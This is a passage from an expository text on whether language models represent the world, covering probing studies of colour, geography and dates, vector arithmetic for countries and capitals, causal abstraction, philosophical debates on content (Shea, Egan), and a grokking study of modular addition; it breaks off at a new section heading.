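Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, looked for such a match with colours. They compared language models with CIELAB, a standard colour space whose three dimensions are lightness, red to green, and blue to yellow. The further apart two colours are in this space, the more different they look to people. To position the 18 most common colour names in the space, the researchers took a survey in which 51 people had named 330 colour samples, and averaged the positions of the samples given each name.

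They then put the colour words into simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and recorded the activations in BERT, RoBERTa and a newer language model called ELECTRA. This gave them two tables of similarities between the same 18 words, one from the model and one from CIELAB. They compared the tables using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The value of τ depends on how often the model's table and CIELAB match on comparisons such as whether "red" is more similar to "orange" or to "blue". It is 1 if they always match and 0 if they match half the time.

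In a second test, the researchers fitted a linear map from the model's vectors to positions in CIELAB. The score is the share of the variation in colour that the map explains, minus the share it explains when the colours are shuffled. They also ran both tests on simpler vectors, including fastText (a relative of word2vec) and plain statistics of which words occur within three words of each other.

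| Source of the vectors | Best τ | Linear map |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| fastText | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Co-occurrence statistics | 0.17 | 0.71 |

A τ of 0.24 means the two rankings agree on about 62% of comparisons, so the match is real but modest. In the table, large language models score only slightly higher than fastText, although Abdou and colleagues conclude that these models capture the colour space markedly better than co-occurrence statistics do. BERT's 0.24 also comes from its best layer, and its average over all layers is 0.19, below fastText's score.

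Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", matched less well, while those that describe many different things matched better. Warm colours generally matched better than cool ones. In preliminary tests, models trained on images as well as text did about as well as the text-only models. People blind from birth also know a good deal about which colours are similar, so language evidently carries some of this information.

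### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from language models. They ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through existing models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families and recorded the activation at the last token of each name. They trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from that activation. They trained only the probes, although Williams writes that they trained the language models as well. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and also probed for three sets of dates.

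The scores below are for names left out of the probes' training data. R² is the share of the variation in the coordinates or dates that a probe predicts, so 1 is perfect.

| Names | What the probe predicts | R², 7 billion parameters | R², 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | Coordinates | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the US | Coordinates | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | Coordinates | 0.219 | 0.359 |
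| Historical figures | Year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | Release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | Publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

A good score doesn't prove that the model contains a map, because the probe may have learned the map itself. Suppose a model has one direction for being in Japan, another for being in Peru, and so on, but no information about where these countries are. A probe could learn the latitude of each country from its own training data and place every city in the middle of its country, which would give a fairly good map of the world.

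Gurnee and Tegmark checked for this by leaving all the places in one country out of a probe's training data, then testing the probe on that country. They measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to a place's true location than it put the place itself. Random guessing would give an error of 0.5. For the largest model, the error was 0.071 when the probe had seen other places in the country and 0.164 when it had not. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others, but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself has learned the geography, because the model might instead have directions representing larger regions that cross borders.

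They also acknowledge that probes don't show that a model uses the information, so they changed the activity of single neurons. Fixing one neuron in the smallest Llama-2 model at different values changed the decade in which the model predicted a song, film or book was written. Setting another neuron to zero worsened the model's predictions most in sentences about types of climate. Later processing clearly uses these neurons. But a neuron whose activity rises with the date, and which the model uses to name a decade, has correlational content. The experiment doesn't show that any part of the model compares two dates or two places.

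Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied a different relation between places, using newer models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They looked for directions that represent being part of a larger place, such as Japan or Asia. They fitted their method on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa, where it picked the correct larger place 70% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. They then edited activations by replacing one direction with another. In one example, they subtracted the direction for India from the activation for the Indian city Silvassa and added the one for Japan, and the model predicted that Silvassa was part of Japan. Between 55% and 65% of such edits made the new answer more probable than the old one.

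This is better evidence of use than a probe can give. It also makes the worry about Gurnee and Tegmark's map more concrete, because these models seem to have directions for countries and regions. A model could use the fact that a place is part of Japan without using its distance from Tokyo. Sakata and colleagues tested only places that the model already assigned correctly, so their results can't show what happens when the usual wording and the facts disagree.

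### Søgaard's reply to the octopus

Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers on the colour study, thinks matches like these answer Bender and Koller. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) accepts that the vector for "dog" has nothing in common with a dog. His argument relies on the vectors being arranged in much the same way as the things. If the two arrangements are similar enough, one can work out which vector goes with which thing without being told.

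Søgaard's main evidence comes from translation. Researchers have aligned the word vectors of two languages well enough to extract a bilingual dictionary without using any translated examples. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if models learned only how the words of a language relate to one another.

But the octopus could do something similar. If it tapped a second cable carrying messages in French, it might notice that the French signals formed much the same patterns as the English ones, and match them up without ever encountering a coconut. Søgaard partly allows for this by separating two kinds of reference. In the weak kind, a model's vectors line up with some other representation of the world, such as an image model's vectors or recordings of brain activity. In the strong kind, they refer to the world itself. Søgaard claims to have evidence for at least the weak kind.

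Søgaard also answers Newman's objection that some matching relation always exists. In these studies, researchers fix the relation in advance, usually as the angle between vectors, rather than choosing one afterwards to fit the world, so a match is not trivial. This is a good reason to think that the matches with colours and places are more than an artefact of the mathematics, but it doesn't show that the models use them.

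Søgaard argues that the matches meet Shea's conditions for use. Language models are sensitive to relations between their vectors, their success depends on inferences about things in the world, and models whose vectors match other languages or databases of facts more closely do better at various tasks.

Each of these points needs more support. An attention head computes dot products between queries and keys, which can stay the same while the angles between embeddings change, so a head can be sensitive to one relation without being sensitive to all of them. Learning the training text better might give a model both a closer match and higher scores, without the match causing the scores. If training rewards a model only for predicting the next token, it is an open question whether its success depends on inferences about things or only on inferences about words.

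Søgaard also argues that a language model can't store all its training text, so it has to guess missing words, and that guessing well requires a model of the world. Yet word2vec also compresses its training text, and it ends up with a compact record of which words occur near each other.

### Coincidence or by-product

Williams describes two ways a model's activations could match the world without representing it. One is coincidence, which is always possible because structural correspondences are so common. Coincidence is unlikely for colours and places, because the match disappeared when Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours, and Gurnee and Tegmark's probes worked on thousands of places that were not in their training data.

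The other explanation is harder to rule out. Let V be a relation between activations, T a relation between words in text, and H a relation between things in the world. If V matches T and T matches H, V will tend to match H too. The model's success might depend only on how well V matches T, in which case the match with H would be a by-product.

Text does mirror the world in this way. Before large language models existed, researchers recovered the rough relative positions of cities from statistics about which names occur together. Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh reported in 2012 that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth. Middle-earth is fictional, so this kind of match can't require contact with the place.

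The same goes for colours, since plain co-occurrence statistics already match CIELAB to some extent. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) also recovered roughly the same arrangement of colours from photographs, by counting which colours occur near each other. A language model that matches CIELAB better than simple counts do may only have learned richer facts about text, such as word order and longer contexts.

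Learning from text alone is not enough reason to dismiss a model's match with the world, since a rat also learns everything about an arena through its senses. The match that matters is the one that explains success without a further fact, as with "Gainesville" and "Florida" in word2vec. If similar activations for "crimson" and "scarlet" help a model predict what comes after those words, the similar use of the two words explains why. An explanation based on how the colours look would also need the fact that people write similar things about colours that look alike.

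A text-only model could still turn out to use a match between its internal representations and the world. For example, a travel diary might describe a drive through a series of small towns that no other text mentions together. A model with an accurate internal map could predict which town probably comes next, while a model that relied on which names usually occur together would have little basis for a prediction. The first model's success at predicting words would depend on how well its map matched the actual layout of the towns. Williams thinks it is an empirical question whether real models do anything like this.

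### Pushing a city away from its location

If a model uses its map, damaging the map should make the model perform worse, and correcting the map should make it perform better. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tested both predictions on GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters.

They first trained probes to predict a city's coordinates from the model's activations. Then they gave the model prompts of the form "Paris is located in the country of", adding the name of the city's administrative district to distinguish cities with the same name. Halfway through the layers, they took the activation at the last token of the city's name and changed it in 80 small steps, either in the direction that brought the probe's prediction closer to the city's true location or in the opposite direction. They put the changed activation back, ran the remaining layers, and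 checked whether the model's next word was the correct country.

| Measure | Pushed towards the true location | Pushed away |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Up by 0.0018 | Down to nearly zero |
| Correct country among the top five words | Up by 0.0035 | Down to nearly zero |
| Average score of the correct country, before softmax | Up by 0.0118 | Down by 9.25 |

The improvement in accuracy is about one extra correct answer for every 550 prompts. If the scores of the other words stayed the same, the improvement in the correct country's score would raise its odds by about 1%, while the damage would cut them by a factor of about 10,000. Both effects are statistically significant.

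Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best, so better spatial information had little to add. The method itself may also be part of the reason. Take a linear probe that predicts latitude and has an error of *e* degrees. If the researchers reduce the squared error by small steps in proportion to its slope, each step multiplies *e* by (1 − c), where c is a small positive number. If they go the other way, each step multiplies *e* by (1 + c). With c = 0.05, 80 steps give

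towards: 0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 0.02

away: 1.05⁸⁰ ≈ 50

Suppose the probe puts Tokyo at 37.7 degrees north, two degrees too far. Pushing the activation towards the true latitude removes almost all of the error, so the probe's estimate moves by only about two degrees. Pushing it away increases the error to about 99 degrees, so the probe now gives a latitude of about 135 degrees, when the maximum is 90. The numbers would be different for the other kinds of probe that Chen and colleagues used, but an activation that has moved so far may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive. This could ruin the prediction even if the model did not use latitude.

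To rule this out, you could push the activation just as far in a random direction. Chen and colleagues report a random-noise control only for a different test, in which they trained a separate classifier to predict a city's country from the model's last layer. Noise had no effect on the classifier's accuracy, while pushing towards the true location improved it. When they pushed Tokyo's activation towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and its scores for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change its answer. A shift towards the target continent is more informative than a collapse in accuracy, because general damage is unlikely to cause it. But the researchers added the classifier themselves, so this test doesn't show what the model itself does with the information.

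Williams gives two reasons why the study does not settle whether the model represents real places. One is that Chen and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it named the actual country. GPT-Neo was trained only to predict text, so it succeeds at its own task when it gives a high probability to whatever word is likely to come next. For most cities, the true country is also the likely word, so the test can't distinguish getting the country right from predicting the text well.

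The other reason is that they changed the match with real locations without comparing it with any alternative. Moving Tokyo's activation away from its true location probably also spoils its match with the way people write about Tokyo. If so, the model would get worse whichever match it relied on.

The experiment also doesn't show that the model uses the distances between cities' activations. Each trial moved one city, and the prompt asked only for that city's country. The model could answer from the region of the space the activation was in, without comparing Tokyo with Osaka or Seoul. The activation would then have correlational content, like a single place cell that makes a rat pull a lever. Distances between activations would represent distances between cities only if something in the model used the distances between activations, for example to work out which of two cities is closer to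 a third.

### Do different models converge on one reality?

Huh and colleagues extend the argument from single models to models in general. They propose that models, including some trained on images and others on text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow. They call this the Platonic hypothesis, after Plato, who compared what we perceive to shadows on the wall of a cave.

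To compare an image model with a language model, they used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the other pictures with the most similar vectors in the image model. For its caption, they found the captions with the most similar vectors in the language model. The score is the average share of these neighbours that the two models have in common:

score = average of (number of shared neighbours / k)

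where k is the number of neighbours they look at. Better language models had higher scores, but the highest was only 0.16 out of 1. With ten neighbours, this means that the two models shared 1.6 of them on average. Chance would give k / (n − 1), where n is the number of pictures, which for 1,024 pictures is about 0.01, or a tenth of a neighbour. So the match is far better than chance and also far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the difference is noise or something important.

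They also give a mathematical argument for why models might converge. It assumes that the world is a series of separate events, each producing exactly one picture and one piece of text, so that either one identifies the event. One model learns from the pictures and another from the text, each by learning to tell items that occur close together from random pairs, much as word2vec does. Under some further conditions, the dot product of two vectors in either model settles at the PMI of the two items plus a constant. Because pictures and text correspond one-to-one with events, the PMI is the same for the pictures, the text and the events themselves. The two models therefore end up with the same dot products, apart from the constants.

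In this imaginary world, the by-product explanation doesn't apply, because text and the world have identical statistics. In reality they differ, since people seldom write that bananas are yellow but write a lot about dragons. Huh and colleagues admit that their argument strictly applies only when no information is lost between the event and the observation. They doubt that words can fully convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse, or that a picture can convey a belief in freedom of speech. They found that more detailed captions made the language models' arrangements more similar to those of the image models, as you would expect if missing information were part of the problem.

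Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measure it. Some measures give higher scores to wider models, which have more numbers in each vector, even if the vectors are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more layers to try, so their best match will tend to be higher by luck alone. (Reporting BERT's best layer in the colour study gives it a similar advantage over fastText, which has only one set of vectors.)

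Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling. They mixed up which caption went with which picture, repeated the whole comparison many times, and found the score that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceeded. They then rescaled the real score so that this threshold became zero:

corrected score = (real score − threshold) / (maximum score − threshold)

Anything below the threshold also counts as zero. If the maximum is 1 and the threshold is 0.60, a score of 0.70 becomes 0.25.

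Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of language and vision models. Measures that compare the whole arrangement of vectors lost most of their trend. For one of them, the correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour measure that Huh and colleagues mainly used. So better models have more nearest neighbours in common, but there is little evidence that the distances between items also match. Gröger and colleagues say that this refines the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it, and they call their version Aristotelian, after Plato's student.

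Landau and Keren say the correction removed many of the reported effects, which is true mainly of the measures that compare whole arrangements. Their own objection is that a shared arrangement doesn't determine what either model represents, and it would apply even if all the effects had survived. They accept that models trained on large amounts of data develop similar useful structures, but object to inferring a single underlying reality from that similarity. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also accepts the similarity and rejects the inference, partly on the grounds that the reality Huh and colleagues describe is not itself a representation, so it is unclear how representations could converge on it.

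Landau and Keren also question whether it makes sense to ask what a network's states represent apart from any particular task. Measures of alignment leave out both the task and how later processing uses the vectors. Two of Cummins's cars could carry perfectly aligned cards, but a card would represent distances on the track only if its car used distances along the card.

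## Countries and capitals as a test of use

Chen and colleagues moved one city's vector at a time, so their experiment could not test whether a model is sensitive to the relation between two vectors. A better test is a task whose answer depends on how two things are related, such as naming a country's capital.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) studied this task in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. The models they tested are now old and range from 124 million to 176 billion parameters. A typical prompt consists of a question about the capital of France, the answer "Paris", and an unanswered question about the capital of Poland.

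### From Poland to Warsaw by addition

To follow the model's progress, the researchers took the vector at the final position after each layer and applied the model's last step to it, skipping the remaining layers. At one stage the top word is "Poland", and some layers later it is "Warsaw". A feed-forward step causes the change by adding a particular vector. Without that addition, the model outputs "Poland".

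Merullo and colleagues then saved the vector and reused it on a prompt for which GPT2-Medium would otherwise have output "China". When they added the vector in the last six of the model's 24 layers, it output "Beijing". Williams illustrates the same effect with Somalia and Mogadishu instead.

The method often failed. Williams reports that the vector had no effect in 37% of cases. In many others, the correct city moved up the model's ranked list of words without reaching the top. The researchers measured this with the reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the word's position on the list. A city that climbs from tenth to second goes from 0.1 to 0.5, but the model still prints the wrong word. The vector for turning verbs into the past tense failed less often.

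### Why one vector is not yet a comparison

An example with made-up numbers shows how a single vector could work for both Poland and China. The first number in each vector is high for words related to Poland, the second is high for words related to China, and the third is positive for capitals and negative for countries. If the vector at the final position is (2, 0, −1), a feed-forward step that adds (0, 0, 2) changes it to (2, 0, 1). The model scores each word by taking the dot product of this vector and the word's output vector.

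| Word | Output vector | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | (1, 0, −1) | 3 | 1 |
| Warsaw | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| China | (0, 1, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| Beijing | (0, 1, 1) | −1 | 1 |

The addition raises the scores of both capitals by 2 and lowers those of both countries by 2, but it carries no information about Poland. "Warsaw" scores higher than "Beijing" because the original vector already gave higher scores to words related to Poland. If the vector at the final position had been (0, 2, −1), "Beijing" would have scored highest after the same addition.

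*Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025) analyses a mathematical model of this kind. In the model, an answer's vector is the sum of a part shared by all answers to the task, a part specific to that answer, and some noise. If a transformer can extract the shared part from the prompt, adding it to the vector of any word that belongs to the task should give the right answer the highest score.

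Nothing in the example compares France with Paris. The model could have learned the vector (0, 0, 2) during training and might add it whenever a prompt asks for a capital. The model would then use the France example in the prompt to identify the task, and an example with any other country would work equally well. A feed-forward step also works on one position at a time, so it never receives the vectors for "France" and "Paris" as two separate inputs.

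Williams speculates about a more ambitious mechanism, in which the model calculates the offset from France to Paris, meaning the vector that leads from one to the other, and applies it to Poland. The relation between two vectors would then affect the answer, so the model would pass the test of causal sensitivity. Williams suggests that attention could bring the two vectors together and that the next feed-forward step could separate them and calculate the offset, but leaves this for future experiments to test.

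One such experiment would slightly shift the vector at "Paris" before any later position uses it. A model that copies the offset should then add a correspondingly shifted vector to Poland, and with the right shift it might answer "Kraków". A model with a stored vector for capitals should still answer "Warsaw", as long as it recognizes the task.

In the example, the model does use one relation between vectors, the dot product of the vector at the final position and the output vector for "Warsaw". But it uses this dot product to predict the next word, just as word2vec uses its dot products to recognize real pairs. On the structural account, the dot product represents how likely "Warsaw" is to come next, which is a fact about text.

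### What later studies add

In word2vec, a separate test program does the vector arithmetic. Feucht, Wallace and Bau ran a similar test on the activations of Llama-2-7b in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025). They put each country and city after the words "She travelled to", took the vector at the last token, and checked whether Athens − Greece gave the same result as Beijing − China. Arithmetic on the raw vectors gave the right word at most about half the time.

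The arithmetic worked much better after they filtered the vectors through the weights of certain attention heads. In earlier work they had found that some heads copy the meanings of whole words and others copy text letter for letter. When they combined the matrices that determine what the meaning-copying heads pass on and applied the result to the vectors for countries and capitals, the arithmetic worked about as well as prompting the model for the answer. The matrices of the text-copying heads raised accuracy on pairs such as "code" and "coding" from about 30% to about 80%.

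The arithmetic works best in the part of the vector that particular heads transmit, which makes it more likely that the model uses the regularity. But Feucht and colleagues, not the model, did the subtraction. They speculate that later feed-forward steps have learned to use these heads' output, and that their own difference vectors may be the same ones Merullo's group found.

*Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) looked at six models on tasks that included countries and capitals. In a three-dimensional space, the vectors for questions, answers and separators formed distinct clusters. So the models carry information about a token's role in the prompt, but the clusters alone don't show that any part of a model subtracts a country's vector from its capital's.

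Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, give some evidence about what adding a vector in a late layer does. They asked three models questions such as which month comes four months after March. To change the input, they took the average vector for another month, subtracted the average for March, and added the difference at the position of "March". To change the prediction, they did the same with vectors at the final position, grouped by the month the model was about to name. Changing the input had most of its effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and changing the prediction had most of its effect in the last third.

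They also found that the angles between late vectors matched how similar the models' predictions were, while their lengths carried information about the context that did not determine the prediction. If GPT2-Medium works similarly, the saved vector in its last six layers probably influenced the choice of the next word. That would fit the interpretation that the relation in use is about words.

### Canberra or Sydney

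Even if a model did calculate the offset from a country to its capital, the offset could correspond either to the political fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland or to the way people use the words "Warsaw" and "Poland". Williams suggests deciding between them with the test for rival structures, which improves each match separately and compares the gains.

Paris is both the capital of France and the French city that people mention most. Australia's capital is Canberra, but "Sydney" probably appears with "Australia" more often. Similarly, Nigeria's capital is Abuja, but Lagos is more commonly associated with the country.

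Suppose researchers find a layer where the offset from "Australia" leads to a point between "Canberra" and "Sydney". They could move the vectors so that it leads closer to "Canberra", and in a separate trial move them the same distance so that it leads closer to "Sydney". They would do the same for many other countries. If the model has only learned to predict text, they should measure its success by the probability it gives to the words people wrote, in all kinds of passages where the relation matters.

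| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Moving towards Canberra helps more | The model uses a match with real capitals, or with something in text that follows them closely |
| Moving towards Sydney helps more | The model uses a match with how often the words occur together |
| Both help about equally | The experiment does not separate the two |
| Neither helps | The model does not use this relation at this layer, or the match is already as good as it needs to be |

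Making each match worse would be a useful check, since the one the model relies on should do more damage when it deteriorates.

The first result in the table would be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose people complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" nine times out of ten and with "Sydney" once. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 80% and "Sydney" 20%, its average loss is

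−0.9 log 0.8 − 0.1 log 0.2 = 0.36

Raising the probability of "Canberra" to 90% lowers the loss to 0.33, and lowering it to 70% raises the loss to 0.44. So on this sentence, a shift towards the real capital would help even a model that represented only what people write after "the capital of". The comparison with Sydney rules out simple co-occurrence, but it can't rule out a match with what people write after that specific phrase.

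A harder test would need capitals that most writers get wrong, as might happen if Poland moved its government to Kraków and few people noticed. A model that only predicts text would usually do better by repeating the mistake. Williams points out that it might still use the true capital as an intermediate step. For instance, to imitate someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the correct answer and then change it. If so, making its internal relation between Australia and Canberra more accurate would help it predict false sentences, which would be good evidence that it represented the real capital.

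### Information, use and error

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed a more general test for representations in language models in 2023. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) restate it in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. An internal state represents a property in the context of a task if it meets three criteria:

- **Information:** the state carries information about the property.
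- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the state can represent the property wrongly.

The saved vector might represent that the prompt asks for a capital. It meets the criterion of information only if the model adds it when a prompt asks for a capital and generally not otherwise. Its effect on the answer is evidence of use. The switch from "China" to "Beijing" can also count as an error, because the researchers made the model behave as if the prompt had asked for a capital when it hadn't.

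If the vector passes, it has correlational content. The criteria concern the information in one state, so they leave open Williams's question about the relation between France and Paris. Harding also lets the researcher specify the task, while Williams wants the model's training to determine it. The task affects which answers are errors. "Sydney" is wrong if the task is to name the capital of Australia, but it may be the best answer if the task is to predict what a confused tourist wrote.

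### Swapping part of one computation into another

Geiger and colleagues try to define exactly what it means for a network to carry out a particular algorithm. Their main example is a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and apes. You see two pairs of objects. The objects in each pair are either the same or different, and you have to say whether that relation is the same in both pairs. The answer is "yes" for two circles and two squares, since both pairs match, and also for a circle with a square and a star with a moon, since neither pair does.

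A simple algorithm works out whether the first pair match, works out whether the second pair match, and then compares the results. A network carries out this algorithm if there is a way to translate its states into the algorithm's steps that still holds after an intervention:

translation of (network after a change) = algorithm after the matching change

This relation is called causal abstraction. It requires the network's states to correlate with the algorithm's steps, and changing a state must also have the same effect as changing the corresponding step.

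Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to illustrate the idea. If we write the four objects as x₁ to x₄, each either 0 or 1, the first four units of the network compute

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

If the first pair match, h₁ and h₂ are both 0, and if they differ, one of the two is 1. h₃ and h₄ work the same way for the second pair. The later layers output "yes" if both pairs match or both differ.

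An interchange intervention runs the network on one input but gives some of its units the values they have on another.

| Run | Objects | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | No |
| B | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | No |
| A with h₃ and h₄ from B | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Yes |

The network answers "no" to both original inputs. After the swap, it behaves as if both pairs matched and answers "yes", as the algorithm predicts. This "yes" can't be a copy of the answer to either input, so it is good evidence that h₃ and h₄ together do the job of the step that checks the second pair.

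In a network that had learned the puzzle from examples, researchers found no group of neurons that matched a step so neatly. They did find a match after rotating the activation space, which means describing the same vectors with different axes. Interpretability researchers commonly allow rotations and other linear transformations.

If we allow any translation, Newman's problem returns. Geiger and colleagues describe a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues that, under fairly weak conditions, every network that solves a task then carries out every algorithm for it. Geiger and colleagues accept such cases as minimal implementations but deny that all of them give good explanations. A good explanation should also predict what the system does with new inputs. If a child uses the simple algorithm to solve the puzzle with shapes and faces, you would expect the child to solve it with arrows too.

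Errors raise a similar difficulty. Suppose a network works perfectly except that it treats a heart and a diamond as the same. If it uses the simple algorithm, its internal state is wrong about that pair. But a longer algorithm with an exception for hearts and diamonds fits the network exactly, and if the network uses that one, it made no error. This is the disjunction problem again. Geiger and colleagues suggest reasons to prefer the simpler algorithm, for example that it may predict more. Shea would look at what training shaped the network to do.

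For capitals, a plausible algorithm has one step that identifies the country, another that identifies the request, and a third that combines them. Adding the saved vector would change the apparent request but leave the country as China. The switch to "Beijing" fits this algorithm well. But the steps are the same whether the last one retrieves which city is the capital or which word usually follows "the capital of China is".

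Causal abstraction alone can't determine which of these descriptions is right. Geiger and colleagues simplify their discussion by assuming that the inputs and outputs already have contents, from which the intermediate steps can get theirs. But for a text-only model, the dispute is over whether the inputs and outputs are about cities or only about words.

### Is it only a cause?

A more basic objection is that none of these experiments requires us to talk about representation. Sprevak and Fallon summarize a 2026 paper in which John Krakauer and William Ramsey make this objection about neuroscience. They argue that researchers overstate what they gain by calling a brain state a representation, because researchers could explain and predict just as much by calling it a causal mediator, a state through which one thing brings about another. Krakauer and Ramsey want further evidence, such as how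 higher-level computations use the state, before calling it a representation.

The saved vector is clearly a causal mediator, because the prompt leads the model to add it, and adding it leads the model to answer "Warsaw". What would we learn by also saying that the vector represents a request for a capital?

Shea considered this sort of challenge in 2018, using an example of Ramsey's. When you fire a rifle, your finger moves the trigger, the trigger releases the firing pin, and the pin sets off the charge. Saying that the pin represents that your finger has moved would only relabel this chain of causes.

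Shea thinks that attributing content is justified when many different causal chains have something in common that a step-by-step description would miss. A rat's many routes to its food, for instance, involve different sights and leg movements. If you recorded only the leg movements, you would see little order. Shea compares this to watching a teenager's thumbs on a phone without seeing the game on the screen. The rat's movements make sense once you know where the food is and what the rat's cells represent, and a false representation can explain why the rat went the wrong way.

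A critic could replace the word "representation" with a description of the correlations, correspondences and functions behind it. Shea replies that describing each separately would be more complicated and would miss that they tend to occur together. If critics accept that these occur together and that this explains the behaviour, Shea thinks the only remaining disagreement is about whether to use the word "representation".

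This reply works well for the rat but less clearly for the saved vector. The same vector turns different countries into their capitals, so it captures something that many cases have in common. It would capture more if the model also produced it for many different wordings, such as "Poland is governed from". But all the causes and effects are text, so a common pattern among them would only justify saying that the vector represents what kind of word the prompt calls for. We would need something like Williams's experiment to justify saying that it represents something about cities.

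The philosopher Frances Egan argues in *How to Think about Mental Content* that a theory of how a system computes needs only mathematical content. For example, one theory of how you reach for a cup has the brain subtract the position of your hand from the position of the cup. A sailor could do the same subtraction to plot a course to buried treasure. The mathematics describes the mechanism equally well in both cases. We need to mention hands, cups or treasure only to explain how the subtraction helps someone reach a cup or find treasure. Egan calls content about such things an "intentional gloss" on the theory.

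Egan imagines a visual mechanism that detects the edges of objects on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an identical mechanism detects shadows. We could say that one represents edges and the other shadows, or we could invent the word "edgedow" to cover both and say that the two mechanisms represent the same thing. Egan thinks the choice depends on what we want to explain and to whom.

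On Egan's view, the theory of the language model would describe a late layer adding a certain vector, and "the model recalls the capital" would be a gloss for people who want to know how it answers geography questions. Under this gloss, the model can still make mistakes, but only relative to the ability we are trying to explain. So Egan would not expect one correct answer to whether the vector is about cities or about words.

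Shea agrees that contents help us see how a system manages its tasks, but denies that they are only a gloss. A system's setting is as real as its internal parts, and Shea thinks it helps fix the contents whatever anyone wants to explain. If moving the offset closer to Canberra improved a model's predictions more than moving it closer to Sydney, that would be true no matter who was asking. Egan could accept this result, since the theory can include facts about the system's surroundings. But if two identical models had learned to do different tasks, Shea could say that their vectors differed in content even if nobody ever studied them, while for Egan the difference would depend partly on what someone wanted to explain.

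## Networks that calculate on circles and curves

In the experiments on countries and capitals, researchers could not show that a model used the relation between two vectors. Arithmetic is a better test because the answer to a sum depends on both numbers, and researchers know exactly which relation among the numbers a network must satisfy.

### Adding by turning

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock of 113 numbers, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of those pairs right but did badly on the rest, so it had only memorized its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers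 call this delayed jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. Its embeddings place the numbers around circles. On a circle where each number is an angle w past the previous one, the number a has coordinates (cos wa, sin wa). To add b, the network rotates the point for a by the angle wb.

It can do this by multiplying coordinates. A turn through an angle β takes the point (1, 0) to (cos β, sin β) and the point (0, 1) to (−sin β, cos β). The point at angle α is cos α times (1, 0) plus sin α times (0, 1), so the turn takes it to

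cos α (cos β, sin β) + sin α (−sin β, cos β)

But a point that starts at α and turns through β ends up at α + β. The two coordinates must therefore be

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is 30°. So 9 is at 270°, with coordinates (0, −1), and 5 is at 150°, with coordinates (−0.87, 0.5). The identities give

cos: 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

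sin: (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°, which is the position of 2.

The network scores each possible answer by the dot product of this point and the answer's point, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. Here, the answer 2 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, gets −1.

On a single clock of 113 numbers, the right answer would score less than 0.002 higher than its neighbours. The network widens this gap by using five circles at once. From one number to the next, the angle changes by 14/113 of a full turn on the first circle, and by 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. The right answer scores 1 on every circle. A number that is one too high scores 0.71 on the first circle but negative on the other four. If the circles counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and the wrong one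 about −2.

### Taking the circles away

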